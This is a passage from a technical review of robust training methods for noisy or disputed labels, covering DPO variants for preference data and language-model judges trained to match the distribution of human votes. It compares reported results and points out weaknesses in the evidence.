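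The full method, AdaptCDRP, starts by training two classifiers on majority votes for 20 to 30 passes. It treats the labels with the lowest losses as probably correct and uses them to estimate the annotators' error rates. In each later pass, it updates the posteriors, assigns pseudo-labels, and uses the robust loss to train each classifier on the other's pseudo-labels. Guo and colleagues show that this loss is approximately the ordinary loss plus a penalty on the most confident predictions.

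They simulated annotators for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with instance-dependent noise, in which the chance of an error depends on the image. Each simulation had five annotators, but the training data kept only one label per image, chosen at random. The table gives test accuracy, averaged over five runs.

| Dataset and error rate | Majority vote | Best competing method | AdaptCDRP |
|---|---|---|---|
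| CIFAR-10, about 20% | 80.9% | 85.4% | 88.1% |
| CIFAR-10, about 35% | 76.1% | 82.0% | 87.4% |
| CIFAR-10, about 50% | 69.7% | 81.3% | 86.6% |
| CIFAR-100, about 20% | 51.0% | 58.7% | 60.2% |
| CIFAR-100, about 35% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 56.7% |
| CIFAR-100, about 50% | 38.5% | 49.0% | 54.2% |

AdaptCDRP lost little accuracy as the error rate rose. On CIFAR-100 at the lowest error rate, it was more accurate than ordinary training on entirely correct labels, which reached 58.8%. Correcting labels can't explain that result, so part of the gain must come from something else in the procedure, perhaps the pair of classifiers or the penalty on confidence.

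The advantage was much smaller with labels from real people. On four such datasets, AdaptCDRP beat the best competing method by 0.1 to 1.1 points, and the smallest gain was within the margin of error. Real annotators' mistakes may not follow the simulated pattern, and these datasets may leave less room for improvement.

Guo and colleagues did vary the radius, which tests the robust set more directly. Accuracy was relatively low at a radius near zero, rose as the radius increased, and fell again when the radius became too large. This is decent evidence that allowing for errors in the posterior helps with image classification.

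The method assumes a single true label throughout, so it has little bearing on judges that should reproduce disagreement. If the population really splits (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) on the committee item, the method would treat the minority votes as errors and, depending on the threshold, either train the model on entailment alone or drop the item. Accuracy against a single correct label can't reveal that the disagreement has been lost, because a model that has learned only the majority opinion scores perfectly.

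## Robust training on human preference comparisons

Much of the human feedback that developers use to train chatbots comes as comparisons, in which an annotator reads a prompt and two replies and picks the better reply. Each comparison usually gets a single vote, so the empirical distribution over its two possible labels is nearly always (1, 0). Several robust training methods address the errors and differences of opinion that a single vote can't show, but they make different assumptions about what might change.

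### From comparisons to a trained model

The Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952, gives each reply a score r and turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t))

Equal scores mean an even split, and a lead of 1.39 means that 80% of people would prefer A. A reward model is a network that learns these scores from comparisons by minimizing

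−log σ(r(chosen reply) − r(rejected reply))

This is the cross-entropy for a target of (1, 0). In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer then trains the chatbot to write high-scoring replies. A penalty, β times the KL divergence, keeps the chatbot close to a reference model, usually its own version from before this stage.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, needs no separate reward model. It uses the chatbot's own probabilities π and those of the reference model as the score:

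r(reply) = β log( π(reply) / π_ref(reply) )

The loss is −log σ(m), where the margin m is the chosen reply's score minus the rejected reply's. Suppose β is 0.1 and training has made the chosen reply 1,000 times as likely as before and the rejected reply a thousandth as likely. The margin is then 1.38 and the loss 0.22. As in other training on majority labels, a single vote pushes the model toward certainty, even if the vote is wrong.

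### Dr. DPO

*Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes pointwise noise, meaning poor replies such as irrelevant or incoherent text, from pairwise noise, meaning comparisons that record the wrong winner.

They argue that DPO already handles pointwise noise. The RLHF objective that DPO solves is equivalent to maximizing the expected reward over all models within some KL radius η of the reference model, and β is the price of moving away from it. Approximately,

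β = √( variance of the reward / 2η )

so a radius four times as large halves β. If poor replies have damaged the reference model, the chatbot needs a larger radius and therefore a smaller β. Wu and colleagues tested this by adding poor replies only to the data that trained the reference model. On movie reviews, a β of 0.01 did better than 0.1 when all of that data was poor, and on a dialogue dataset the best β fell as the share of poor replies rose.

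The experiments support the advice about β, but the link to robust optimization is weaker. Robust optimization trains a model against the worst-case distribution, whereas this method selects the chatbot's own distribution to maximize reward. A simpler explanation is that a model with a bad starting point improves more when training lets it move further from that point.

For pairwise noise, Wu and colleagues propose Dr. DPO, which replaces the average of the DPO losses ℓᵢ with

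−β′ log( average of exp(−ℓᵢ/β′) )

This resembles the dual for a KL set, but the signs are reversed, so pairs with a high loss get less weight. At the default β′ of 1, a pair's weight is proportional to the probability the model gives to the recorded preference. This is in effect the best-case reweighting from the previous section.

Dr. DPO is better understood as a soft filter for suspicious labels than as worst-case training, because its weights favor the pairs on which the model already does well. Wu and colleagues describe these weights as a worst-case distribution, but the Dr. DPO loss never exceeds the ordinary average, which is the minimum for a worst-case loss. For the previous section's four examples, with losses of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 3.0, the Dr. DPO loss is 0.56 and the average is 0.98.

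The main experiment used Anthropic's HH dataset of about 170,000 dialogues and a model with 2.8 billion parameters. Wu and colleagues randomly swapped chosen and rejected replies in the training data and left the test labels unchanged. The table gives the percentage of test comparisons on which each model scored the chosen reply higher. It includes rDPO, an earlier method by Chowdhury and colleagues that corrects the loss for random flips at an assumed rate.

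| Training labels flipped | DPO | rDPO | Dr. DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.6 | 64.4 | 66.2 |
| 10% | 62.3 | 62.7 | 65.4 |
| 20% | 61.3 | 62.5 | 64.2 |
| 30% | 58.5 | 60.6 | 62.7 |
| 40% | 55.2 | 57.1 | 58.8 |

Dr. DPO outperforms DPO at every flip rate, but most of its lead is present without any added flips. It leads by 2.6 points with no added flips and by 3.6 points with 40%. Wu and colleagues suggest that the original labels already contain errors, which is plausible, though a general regularizing effect would produce the same result.

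GPT-4 compared replies from models trained with DPO and Dr. DPO against the chosen replies in the dataset. As the share of flipped preference labels rose from 0% to 40%, DPO's win rate fell from 54.4% to 49.0%, while Dr. DPO's rose from 56.7% to 61.7%. Wrong labels should not make a chatbot better, so at least part of Dr. DPO's increase is probably measurement noise.

Later reruns support Dr. DPO's resistance to random label flips more than its gain on unaltered data. *PORT* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports win rates of 53.4% for DPO and 61.8% for Dr. DPO after 40% of the HH training labels were flipped at random. *Leveraging Robust Optimization for LLM Alignment under Distribution Shifts* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports nearly equal win rates on the same dataset without flips. They were 74.8% for DPO and 75.2% for Dr. DPO with one base model, and 72.9% and 73.0% with another.

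### Robustness to a different mix of comparisons

Other methods do train against a worst case. In *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025), the adversary can change the joint distribution of prompts, replies and labels. The KL version, KLDPO, uses the exponential weights from the previous section, so high-loss pairs get more weight. For the Wasserstein version, WDPO, finding the worst altered examples would be slow, so the program adds a penalty to the DPO loss instead:

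WDPO loss = average loss + ρ √( average squared length of the loss's gradient with respect to the example )

This discourages the model from reacting sharply to small changes in an example. The guarantees are weaker than for ordinary DPO. In the proven bounds, halving the parameter error takes 16 times as much data for the robust methods and four times as much for DPO. The researchers leave open whether a better analysis could remove this difference.

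Xu, Vemuri and colleagues changed the evaluation preferences rather than flipping labels. They trained models on preferences that mostly rewarded text expressing fear, then evaluated them with reward functions that increasingly favored anger. DPO did best when the evaluation matched the training and got much worse as the two diverged, while WDPO and KLDPO stayed fairly stable. Reward models supplied the preferences, so the shift was a change of scoring rule rather than a new group of people.

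They also report large gains on general benchmarks. For a LLaMA model with 8 billion parameters, KLDPO raised the instruction-following score from 0.62 to 0.75 and the hard mathematics score from 0.03 to 0.22. But Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, trained the same base model with ordinary DPO on different data and got 0.754 and 0.195. The DPO baseline may therefore have damaged the model, and KLDPO may mainly have avoided that damage.

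*Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović, 2025) focuses on prompts that differ from those in training. It applies a total-variation set separately to the reward model, the reinforcement learning stage and DPO. In each batch, the method finds the weights that give the highest loss within a distance ρ of equal weights. With ten pairs and ρ = 0.2, the two easiest pairs get no weight and the hardest gets 30%. With ρ = 1, the method trains on the hardest pair alone.

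They trained on one collection of preference data and tested on others (RewardBench, HHH Alignment and MT Bench), again without flipping labels. The table shows accuracy for a model with 2 billion parameters, with DPO results in the last three columns.

| Radius ρ | Reward model, RewardBench | DPO, training collection | DPO, HHH Alignment | DPO, MT Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary) | 72.3 | 60.9 | 69.2 | 61.1 |
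| 0.2 | 72.9 | 61.7 | 69.0 | 62.5 |
| 0.4 | 61.0 | 62.2 | 68.5 | 64.4 |
| 0.8 | 54.1 | 64.4 | 70.6 | 63.5 |
| 1.0 | 46.4 | 64.5 | 64.5 | 62.5 |

For the reward model, the best average gain is 0.6 points, which is within the margin of error. Accuracy on reasoning rose from 66.8% to 71.4%, but accuracy on difficult chat prompts fell from 45.0% to 42.5%. The DPO gains are larger, and the biggest are on the collection the model was trained on. Protection against a shift normally lowers accuracy somewhat when no shift occurs, so these gains may come from extra training on hard pairs rather than from robustness to new prompts.

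Neither group tested its methods with flipped labels. This is a significant gap because both methods give high-loss pairs more weight, and weighting high-loss examples more heavily made DRO fragile when Zhai and colleagues flipped labels.

### Weighting by the source of the replies

Zhu, Liu and colleagues try to prevent unreliable examples from dominating the worst case. Their method, DoRA, is for datasets that mix replies people preferred with replies that language models wrote. A small classifier estimates the probability c that a reply comes from the preferred group. The ratio c/(1 − c), adjusted for the sizes of the groups, estimates how much more common such a reply is there than in its own source. A reply with a c of 0.8 gets a ratio of 4 if the groups are equally large, although the program adds a constant to the denominator to prevent extreme values. The method averages the ratios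 for all the replies to a prompt into one weight hᵢ and uses it inside a KL robust loss:

λ log( average of exp(hᵢℓᵢ/λ) )

An example with a loss of 3.0 and a weight of 0.2 therefore counts as if its loss were 0.6.

In the main experiments, each prompt had its two original replies and two synthetic ones, and the researchers did not flip any labels. GPT-4o compared the trained models' replies with those in the dataset. The table gives win rates for RRHF, LIRE and a version of DPO, three methods of training on ranked lists of replies.

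| Loss and task | Ordinary | Worst case only | Classifier weights only | Both (DoRA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, dialogue | 75.0 | 76.0 | 74.5 | 78.0 |
| DPO, summaries | 53.3 | 54.0 | 55.0 | 55.3 |
| RRHF, dialogue | 76.5 | 77.0 | 80.5 | 79.8 |
| RRHF, summaries | 70.0 | 52.8 | 48.3 | 72.0 |
| LIRE, dialogue | 72.8 | 65.0 | 80.8 | 84.0 |
| LIRE, summaries | 82.5 | 70.0 | 78.3 | 81.0 |

Worst-case training alone helped by at most one point and hurt by up to 17. DoRA improved on ordinary training in five of the six rows. In the fourth row, however, each part alone did serious harm, but the two together helped slightly. This is hard to explain and suggests that some of these runs were unstable. The method also depends on knowing where each reply came from.

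### Estimating which labels are flipped

*When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) treats each recorded preference as a true one that something may have reversed afterwards. If the model thinks the recorded preference is correct with probability p, and labels on this pair flip with probability ε, then the probability of seeing that record is

(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)

FA-DPO uses the negative log of this quantity as its loss. It estimates ε for each pair by logistic regression on the lengths of the two replies, how predictable they are under the model, and the difference in their scores. A pair with an ε of 0.5 has no influence on the chatbot, and a higher ε reverses the direction of training.

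Votes don't reveal p and ε separately. If 66% of people would record a preference for A, the true share p could be 90% with a flip rate ε of 30%, or 66% with no flips. The proof that FA-DPO recovers the right model assumes correct flip probabilities, and the proof that it finds those probabilities assumes an accurate model. In practice, FA-DPO relies on the tendency of networks to learn general patterns before they memorize errors.

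Xu, Ye and colleagues flipped training labels and kept the test labels unchanged. Instead of flipping at random, they calculated a flip probability for each pair from its features and flipped every pair above 0.8. With 40% of the UltraFeedback labels flipped, a one-billion-parameter model reached 51.9% accuracy under DPO and 70.8% under FA-DPO, while the best of the other robust methods reached 54.1%. On an easier dataset, FA-DPO kept 98.8% accuracy when DPO fell to 58.6%.

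These are big improvements, but the test suits the method unusually well. The researchers generated the flips with a logistic formula, and FA-DPO fits another logistic formula. They restricted FA-DPO to length features in these tests to create some mismatch, but the flip probabilities they plotted followed length closely. Real annotators' mistakes may be much harder to predict.

### Random and targeted flips

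Tests of PORT, a late 2026 method from Zhu, Wei and colleagues, show how much the pattern of flips matters. PORT weights individual tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes, and gives less weight to positions where the model finds the rejected reply's token more likely than the chosen reply's. They tested it with two kinds of 40% training noise. One flipped labels at random, and the other made flips more likely when the two replies were close in quality. PORT's win rate was 65.9% with random flips and 62.5% with quality-dependent flips. Dr. DPO's fell from 61.8% to 58.5%, while DPO's stayed at about 53%.

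Jian and Yang's method, TPO, has separate sets for the mix of groups, the prompts and the preferred label. For the label, the adversary can flip a share ρ of the probability, which gives an exact formula:

−log σ(m) + ρ max(m, 0)

With ρ = 0.2, this gives the maximum-entropy prediction of 0.80, as in the earlier example with one vote. Label smoothing would add ρm instead, so the two losses are identical whenever the model's ranking matches the recorded preference.

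Jian and Yang used only this part of TPO when they compared methods under flipped training labels. When they flipped the labels of randomly chosen pairs, rDPO did best. When they flipped the labels of the pairs with the largest difference in reward, Dr. DPO did well at low flip rates and TPO did best at high ones. The test labels were clean in both cases.

They also changed the scoring rule from one based mostly on fear to one based mostly on anger, much as Xu, Vemuri and colleagues had done. The table shows average accuracy under the new rule for two small models.

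| Method | Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | LLaMA-3.2, 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 82.9 | 86.9 |
| Dr. DPO | 82.2 | 82.9 |
| WDPO | 84.0 | 85.3 |
| TPO, all three sets | 85.4 | 88.3 |

Dr. DPO, which resists random label flips, did worse than DPO on both models when the preferences themselves changed. WDPO had an advantage on only one model. On the Qwen model, TPO reached 85.0% with its prompt set alone but only 83.3% with its label set alone, even though the preferences had changed, so the names of the sets don't reliably indicate why the method works.

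### What each method assumes can change

| Method | What may change | What the experiments changed |
|---|---|---|
| Dr. DPO | The preferred label | Random flips in training |
| KLDPO and WDPO | Prompts, replies and labels together | The scoring rule at test time |
| Robust RLHF and DPO | The mix of comparisons, mainly the prompts | The test datasets |
| DoRA | The source of the replies | Synthetic replies added to training |
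| FA-DPO | The preferred label, depending on the pair | Training flips set by features of the pair |
| PORT | The preferred label | Random flips in training, and flips concentrated on close pairs |
| TPO | Groups, prompts and labels | All three at test time; random and targeted flips in training |

None of these experiments added noise to test labels or isolated a change in the population of annotators, although Xu, Vemuri and colleagues give such a change as a main reason for their work. A reweighting method can't fully represent this change, because it can't turn a recorded vote for A into a vote for B. KLDPO can only give more weight to other comparisons on which someone recorded the less common view.

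### Why random flips differ from a consistent bias

Random flips weaken a majority without reversing it. If 80% of people prefer A and 40% of the labels flip at random, 56% of the records still favor A, so a model with enough data can learn the right order. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) gives some evidence for this. The same scaling trend appeared, with a slightly looser fit, after simulated preference noise changed 33.6% of 300,000 labels.

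A consistent bias among annotators can reverse the majority, and more data then makes the model more confident in the wrong answer. Suppose that 70% of the votes on some type of comparison favor reply A. In one case, everyone prefers A, but 30% of the labels were flipped at random. In another, B is better by the developer's standard, but 70% of annotators choose A because it is longer. The votes are the same in both cases, so a method that uses only the votes learns the same thing from both. The table shows the calculated results of several methods for a model that can assign any probability to this type of comparison.

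| Training method | Probability that A is better |
|---|---|
| KLDPO, temperature of 1 | 0.60 |
| DPO | 0.70 |
| rDPO, assuming 30% flips | 1.00 |
| Dr. DPO, β′ of 1 | 1.00 |

rDPO and Dr. DPO recover exactly the right answer in the first case but are the most wrong in the second. There, Dr. DPO removes the votes for B because the model assigns them low probability, even though they are the only correct votes. It would also remove the votes of a genuine 30% minority, so it is a poor choice for training a judge that should reproduce disagreement.

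When Xu, Ye and colleagues flipped labels according to features of the pair, rDPO's accuracy on UltraFeedback fell from 70.1% to 47.7% as the flip rate rose from 0% to 40%. At the 40% rate, rDPO did worse than guessing and worse than ordinary DPO, which scored 51.9%.

Methods that use more information than the votes can still miss a bias. DoRA's classifier learns what people prefer from the same votes, so it would also learn their bias toward long replies. The only length information FA-DPO uses is the average length of the two replies and how much their lengths differ. It can learn that labels are unreliable when the lengths differ a lot, but not that annotators tend to pick the longer reply. To correct that tendency, a developer needs other evidence, such as comparisons between replies of equal length.

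## Experiments on language-model judges

Chen and colleagues report that their trained judges come much closer to human votes than judges trained in the usual way. Unlike the usual method, theirs trains on the full distribution of votes instead of the majority label, and uses an adversary to alter that target during training. The experiments give good evidence that the first change helps, but less evidence about the second.

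### Four datasets and two open models

Chen and colleagues used four datasets, training on 80% of each and testing on the rest. SNLI and MNLI supply 10,000 inference items each, with five annotators per item. SummEval supplies 5,104 cases in which experts and crowd workers rated a news summary from 1 to 5 on fluency, coherence, consistency or relevance. MT-Bench supplies pairs of chatbot replies to 80 multi-turn questions, and for each pair at least one person chose reply A, reply B or a tie.

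Chen and colleagues trained two open models, Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters and LLaMA 3.1 with 8 billion. They prompted each judge to answer with only a label, such as "neutral" or "4". Before answering, the model computes a logit for every token it could write. The program takes the five highest logits, turns them into probabilities and merges synonyms of the same label. It uses only five because the researchers also tested OpenAI's models, and OpenAI's interface returns at most five.

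The baselines are the untrained model and the same model trained on majority labels. The table gives the KL divergence from the human votes, with accuracy against the majority label in brackets.

| Dataset and model | Untrained | Majority labels | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI, Qwen2.5 | 2.08 (83.1%) | 0.72 (92.6%) | 0.31 (93.0%) |
| SNLI, LLaMA 3.1 | 0.90 (64.9%) | 0.75 (91.7%) | 0.32 (91.8%) |
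| MNLI, Qwen2.5 | 1.77 (83.5%) | 0.74 (89.2%) | 0.23 (89.0%) |
| MNLI, LLaMA 3.1 | 0.67 (70.5%) | 0.66 (89.2%) | 0.26 (89.2%) |
| SummEval, Qwen2.5 | 4.94 (22.7%) | 0.74 (45.8%) | 0.52 (46.6%) |
| SummEval, LLaMA 3.1 | 3.60 (29.5%) | 0.59 (45.9%) | 0.51 (47.8%) |
| MT-Bench, Qwen2.5 | 3.36 (62.0%) | 0.83 (63.0%) | 0.68 (63.6%) |
| MT-Bench, LLaMA 3.1 | 1.58 (53.4%) | 0.82 (61.4%) | 0.72 (63.6%) |

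The full method beats majority-label training on KL divergence in all eight comparisons, by 0.08 to 0.51. Accuracy barely changes on the inference datasets and rises by at most 2.2 points elsewhere. The method therefore mostly changes how a judge distributes probability across labels, and seldom changes which label it ranks first. The preprint's abstract lists accuracy among the improvements, while the abstract of the conference version by Chen and colleagues calls accuracy "competitive", which fits the results better.

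The untrained judges do badly, and even GPT-4o's divergence ranges from 1.16 to 2.82 across the four datasets, because KL divergence penalizes extreme confidence. If one annotator in five chose a label that the judge gives a probability of one in a million, that label alone adds 2.4 to the divergence. On SNLI, GPT-4o has an accuracy of 85.5%, 20 points higher than untrained LLaMA, but its KL divergence of 1.75 is about twice as large. This result, from Chen and colleagues' own table, is a clear exception to their conclusion that more capable models are naturally closer to human distributions.

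### Removing the adversary

Chen and colleagues removed one part of the method at a time on two of the datasets. These are the resulting KL divergences:

| Training | Qwen2.5, MNLI | Qwen2.5, SummEval | LLaMA 3.1, MNLI | LLaMA 3.1, SummEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels only | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| Full method | 0.23 | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| Without the adversary | 0.25 | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.62 |
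| Without the majority-label term | 0.23 | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| Without the KL term | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

For Qwen2.5, adding the adversary lowers the divergence from 0.25 to 0.23 on MNLI and from 0.64 to 0.52 on SummEval, without changing accuracy. For LLaMA, the divergence falls by 0.06 on MNLI and 0.11 on SummEval, while accuracy drops by 0.4 points on MNLI and rises by 1.9 points on SummEval.

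The adversary only alters the target of the KL term, so without that term the method is ordinary majority-label training, and the last row should match the first. The two rows differ by 0.01 to 0.06, which gives an estimate of how much results vary between runs. The adversary's gains on MNLI are no larger than that. Its gains on SummEval are about twice the largest difference, so they are more likely to be real. The estimate is rough because judges trained on majority labels are very confident, and their KL divergence may be less stable than that of the other judges.

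Chen and colleagues' test with perturbed labels has a similar mismatch. With no perturbation, Qwen2.5 scores 0.271 on MNLI without the adversary and 0.243 with it, instead of the 0.25 and 0.23 reported elsewhere. The settings may have differed slightly. Whatever the reason, each training method's two scores differ by up to 0.02, while the adversary's effect is only 0.02 to 0.03.

Repeated runs would have settled this, but the preprint reports none. It also describes no validation set, although the researchers tried six radii and six weights for the KL term. If they compared these settings on the test items, training with the adversary had an unfair advantage, because they could pick the best of five nonzero radii, while training without it had only one. When five settings are equally good, the lowest of their results is, on average, 1.16 standard deviations below the mean. With a standard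 deviation of 0.02 between runs, that alone would produce an apparent gain of 0.023.

The preprint doesn't mention keeping summaries of the same article, or replies to the same MT-Bench question, on one side of the train-test split. If related items appear on both sides, the test scores overstate how well every trained judge performs.

### The sweep of radii

A sweep over the adversary's radius gives stronger evidence that the adversary helps. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 on all four datasets with each of the six radii, from 0 to 0.25. Training without an adversary (radius 0) usually gave the highest divergence, and the divergence generally fell as the radius grew. Random variation is unlikely to produce such a trend on several datasets at once.

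The gains shrank at larger radii, most visibly on MNLI. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the size of the perturbation, but their search may also be running out of steps, as it did on the committee item before reaching a radius of 0.25. When that happens, raising the radius further has no effect, so the sweep can't show how a judge would perform against the true worst case in a larger set.

The same experiments varied the weight on the KL term. Results improved as the weight rose from 0 to about 0.8 and then got noticeably worse at 1.0, so the method keeps a little of the majority-label loss. For LLaMA on MNLI, removing that loss made the result worse by 0.07, slightly more than removing the adversary did.

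### Calibrating a judge without retraining it

Neither baseline includes *post-hoc calibration*, a much simpler remedy for overconfidence that adjusts a trained model's probabilities without changing the model. The simplest version, temperature scaling, divides all the logits by one number T before converting them into probabilities.

Suppose a judge trained on majority labels predicts (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) for the committee item, where the votes are (0.6, 0.2, 0.2). The KL divergence is 0.90. Temperature scaling with T = 3 changes the prediction to (0.70, 0.15, 0.15) and reduces the divergence to 0.02. But the same T applies to every item, so if the judge makes the same original prediction on an item with unanimous votes, scaling raises the divergence from 0.02 to 0.36. Temperature scaling works well only if the judge is already less confident on the items that divide people.

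The value of T depends on the data the developer fits it to. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (Dogah, 2026) showed this with ChaosNLI, the inference items that Nie and colleagues had relabelled with 100 votes each. Dogah trained three small language models on majority labels, then fitted one temperature to ordinary majority-label validation data and another to the vote distributions of half the ChaosNLI items, and tested both on the other half. The second temperature was about 2.2 to 3.5 times as high. It also lowered the Brier score, the sum of squared differences between predicted and human shares, in all six comparisons, by 0.045 to 0.134. The largest drop was from 0.302 to 0.169.

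These models are weak, and they were right on only about half of the MNLI items. Still, correcting with a single number removed much of the error left by majority-label training. The same correction would probably remove some of the gap between Chen and colleagues' majority-label judges and their full method.

*LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) tested three calibration methods on four language models that labelled the emotions in 2,000 texts without fine-tuning. The most flexible method, which fits a separate rising curve for each emotion, consistently brought the models closest to the human distributions. But the best calibrated model still performed much worse than a fine-tuned one.

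A calibrator may also leave the order of items unchanged. *Quantiles, Not Points* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) compared 17 calibration methods on five datasets, using judges that give ratings from 1 to 5. The best method overall, quantile matching, replaces a judge's score at a given percentile with the human score at the same percentile. It cut the median absolute error by 31%, but the median rank correlation with human ratings was 0.494 both before and after calibration. Because quantile matching aligns the spread of ratings over the whole dataset, it also can't identify which summaries people disagree about.

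The main attraction is that few labels are needed. Subasic and colleagues found that giving conventional methods ten times as many labels reduced the error by only 4.3%, and that methods which learn one example at a time could stop after 200 examples and do about as well as with all the data. The exception was BiGGen Bench, where the scoring instructions change from item to item. None of the methods got its error there to within 5% of the average for methods fitted to all the data at once.

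### The 2026 re-implementation

Lyu and colleagues compared several of these approaches under the same conditions. They rebuilt Chen and colleagues' method with the same loss, radius, step size and number of steps, and tested it on 14 benchmarks with Qwen2.5. They also made a few changes, most of them improvements. They kept the checkpoint that did best on a validation set, trained longer on the smallest datasets, put related items on the same side of each split, and averaged the main results over three random seeds. On SummEval, they used only the expert ratings. They trained small added matrices instead of all the model's weights, since the original paper doesn't specify this.

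Their measure is the Jensen-Shannon distance. It compares each of two distributions with their average, so it stays finite even when a label has zero probability in one of them, and it can't exceed 0.83. The table shows the distance from human votes for the untrained judge, two calibrators, the re-implemented method, and Lyu and colleagues' own method, which adds a learned correction to one layer of a frozen judge.

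| Method | Mean over 14 benchmarks | ChaosNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained judge | 0.565 | 0.371 |
| Temperature scaling, fitted to votes | 0.476 | 0.220 |
| Dirichlet calibration | 0.377 | 0.214 |
| Steering a frozen judge | 0.352 | 0.198 |
| Chen and colleagues' method, re-implemented | 0.338 | 0.184 |

The re-implemented method has the lowest mean and beats steering on 13 of the 14 benchmarks. This is useful confirmation because an independent group got good results with the published method on many datasets its inventors had not used.

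Dirichlet calibration multiplies the log-probabilities by a small matrix, adds a constant for each label and converts the result back into probabilities. For five ratings it has only 30 parameters, against 10.1 million for the fine-tuned judge, but it achieves 83% of the fine-tuned judge's reduction in mean distance. Temperature scaling achieves only 39%, because it can't change which rating is the most probable. On SummEval's consistency scores, about 85% of the experts' ratings are a 5. The untrained judge's distance from the experts there is 0.772, and temperature scaling only reduces it to 0.622. Dirichlet calibration can shift probability toward a 5 on every item and reduces the distance to 0.209, close to the fine-tuned judge's 0.179.

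Fine-tuning has a clearer advantage in ranking. In a single run on the 11 benchmarks with ordered ratings, the rank correlation between the judge's expected score and the mean human score was 0.449 for the untrained judge, 0.579 with steering, and 0.630 after fine-tuning. The fine-tuned judge has learned something about individual items that a fixed correction to its output could not have supplied.

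ChaosNLI is the most relevant benchmark for robust training because it is close to the situation the method is meant for. The judges learned from 17,986 items with five votes each, and the test compares them with 100 votes on each of 3,113 other items. The large number of test votes also makes the score easier to interpret. If a population splits (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), a judge that predicts this split perfectly will still be, on average, about 0.31 away from the votes of three random people, but only about 0.04 from the votes of 100. Most of the other benchmarks have three to five raters per item, so much of their remaining distance may be sampling error that no judge could remove.

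A score of 0.184 on ChaosNLI therefore leaves room for improvement. It is also only 0.036 better than temperature scaling, which achieves 81% of the same improvement over the untrained judge.

### Transfer and small training sets

Robust training might help when a judge is used on a new task. Lyu and colleagues tested this with seven benchmarks that use five ordered ratings, training judges on one benchmark and testing them on another. They scored predictions against individual ratings with the ranked probability score, which penalizes a prediction more the further it is from the rating. Lower scores are better.

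| Method | Trained on the same benchmark | Trained on another benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained judge | 1.096 | 1.096 |
| Dirichlet calibration | 0.489 | 0.732 |
| Steering a frozen judge | 0.473 | 0.850 |
| Chen and colleagues' method, re-implemented | 0.450 | 0.786 |

All the methods still beat the untrained judge after the move, but their ranking changes, and the simple calibrator does best. The adversary's perturbation set contains other splits of votes on the training items, not other items or rating criteria, so there was little reason to expect the adversary to help with this kind of change.

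Small training sets also reduce the advantage of fine-tuning. With 100 labelled items, the re-implemented method did slightly worse than Dirichlet calibration on two of three benchmarks and slightly better on the third. With 1,000 items from a sentiment dataset, it led by 0.451 to 0.491. All the methods could also use the full validation set, so they had access to more labels than these training-set sizes.

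Lyu and colleagues did not train the same judge without the adversary, so their results support the method as a whole but do not show whether the adversary contributes anything.

### Many prompts with one label, or fewer with ten

The adversary is meant to compensate for few votes per item. A developer could instead collect more votes per item, but with a fixed budget that means fewer items. *Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared the two ways of allocating 50,000 labels on pairs of replies. One training set had 5,000 prompts with ten labels each, and the other had 50,000 prompts with one each.

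With ten labels per item, they trained the judge to write out the share of votes for reply B. With one label per item, they used reinforcement learning. The judge states a probability p that B is better and receives a reward of 1 − (p − y)², where y is 1 if the label favors B and 0 otherwise. If 70% of people prefer B, the average reward is highest at p = 0.7, so a judge can learn the right distribution even when each item has only one vote.

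The table gives the mean squared error against ten labels per item on 1,000 test prompts.

| Training | Gemma 2, 9 billion parameters | Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.116 | 0.178 |
| None, with temperature scaling | 0.084 | 0.117 |
| 5,000 prompts, ten labels each | 0.097 | 0.114 |
| 50,000 prompts, one label each | 0.076 | 0.089 |

Both models did better with the larger set of prompts. Since the training algorithm differed too, Li and colleagues also ran reinforcement learning on the 5,000 prompts with Qwen2.5. The resulting judge did better than the untrained one but worse than the one trained with reinforcement learning on 50,000 prompts, which supports their explanation that variety matters more than precise targets. However, if both runs made a single pass through their data, the larger set also gave the model ten times as many training examples.

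Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model, labeled each pair in the role of a randomly chosen persona, such as a safety advocate or someone who values brevity. Real people may disagree in less regular ways than these personas do. The judges were also tested on a benchmark with three human votes per item, where Gemma agreed with the majority on 73.2% of items after training on many prompts and 68.6% after training on fewer. This result is encouraging, but it covers only the majority verdict.

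The result weakens the case for protecting against errors in each item's target separately. Sampling error in one item's votes is as likely to raise a prediction as to lower it, and a model that treats similar items alike averages much of this error out. Training against an adversary should help most when the model can memorize individual items, which is more likely with a small dataset or many passes through it.

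### How much the adversary contributes

The unperturbed results for Qwen2.5 show how much of the gain on each of the four datasets comes from the adversary. The last column, calculated from Chen and colleagues' figures, divides the improvement from adding the adversary by the total improvement over majority-label training.

| Dataset | Majority labels | Vote distributions | Vote distributions and adversary | Adversary's share of the gain |
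|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 0.715 | 0.334 | 0.324 | 3% |
| MNLI | 0.742 | 0.271 | 0.243 | 6% |
| SummEval | 0.743 | 0.639 | 0.525 | 52% |
| MT-Bench | 0.833 | 0.831 | 0.675 | 99% |

On the inference datasets, nearly all of the gain comes from using the full distribution of votes. The adversary's share is so small that it could be due to chance. For LLaMA on MNLI, its share is somewhat larger, at 15%.

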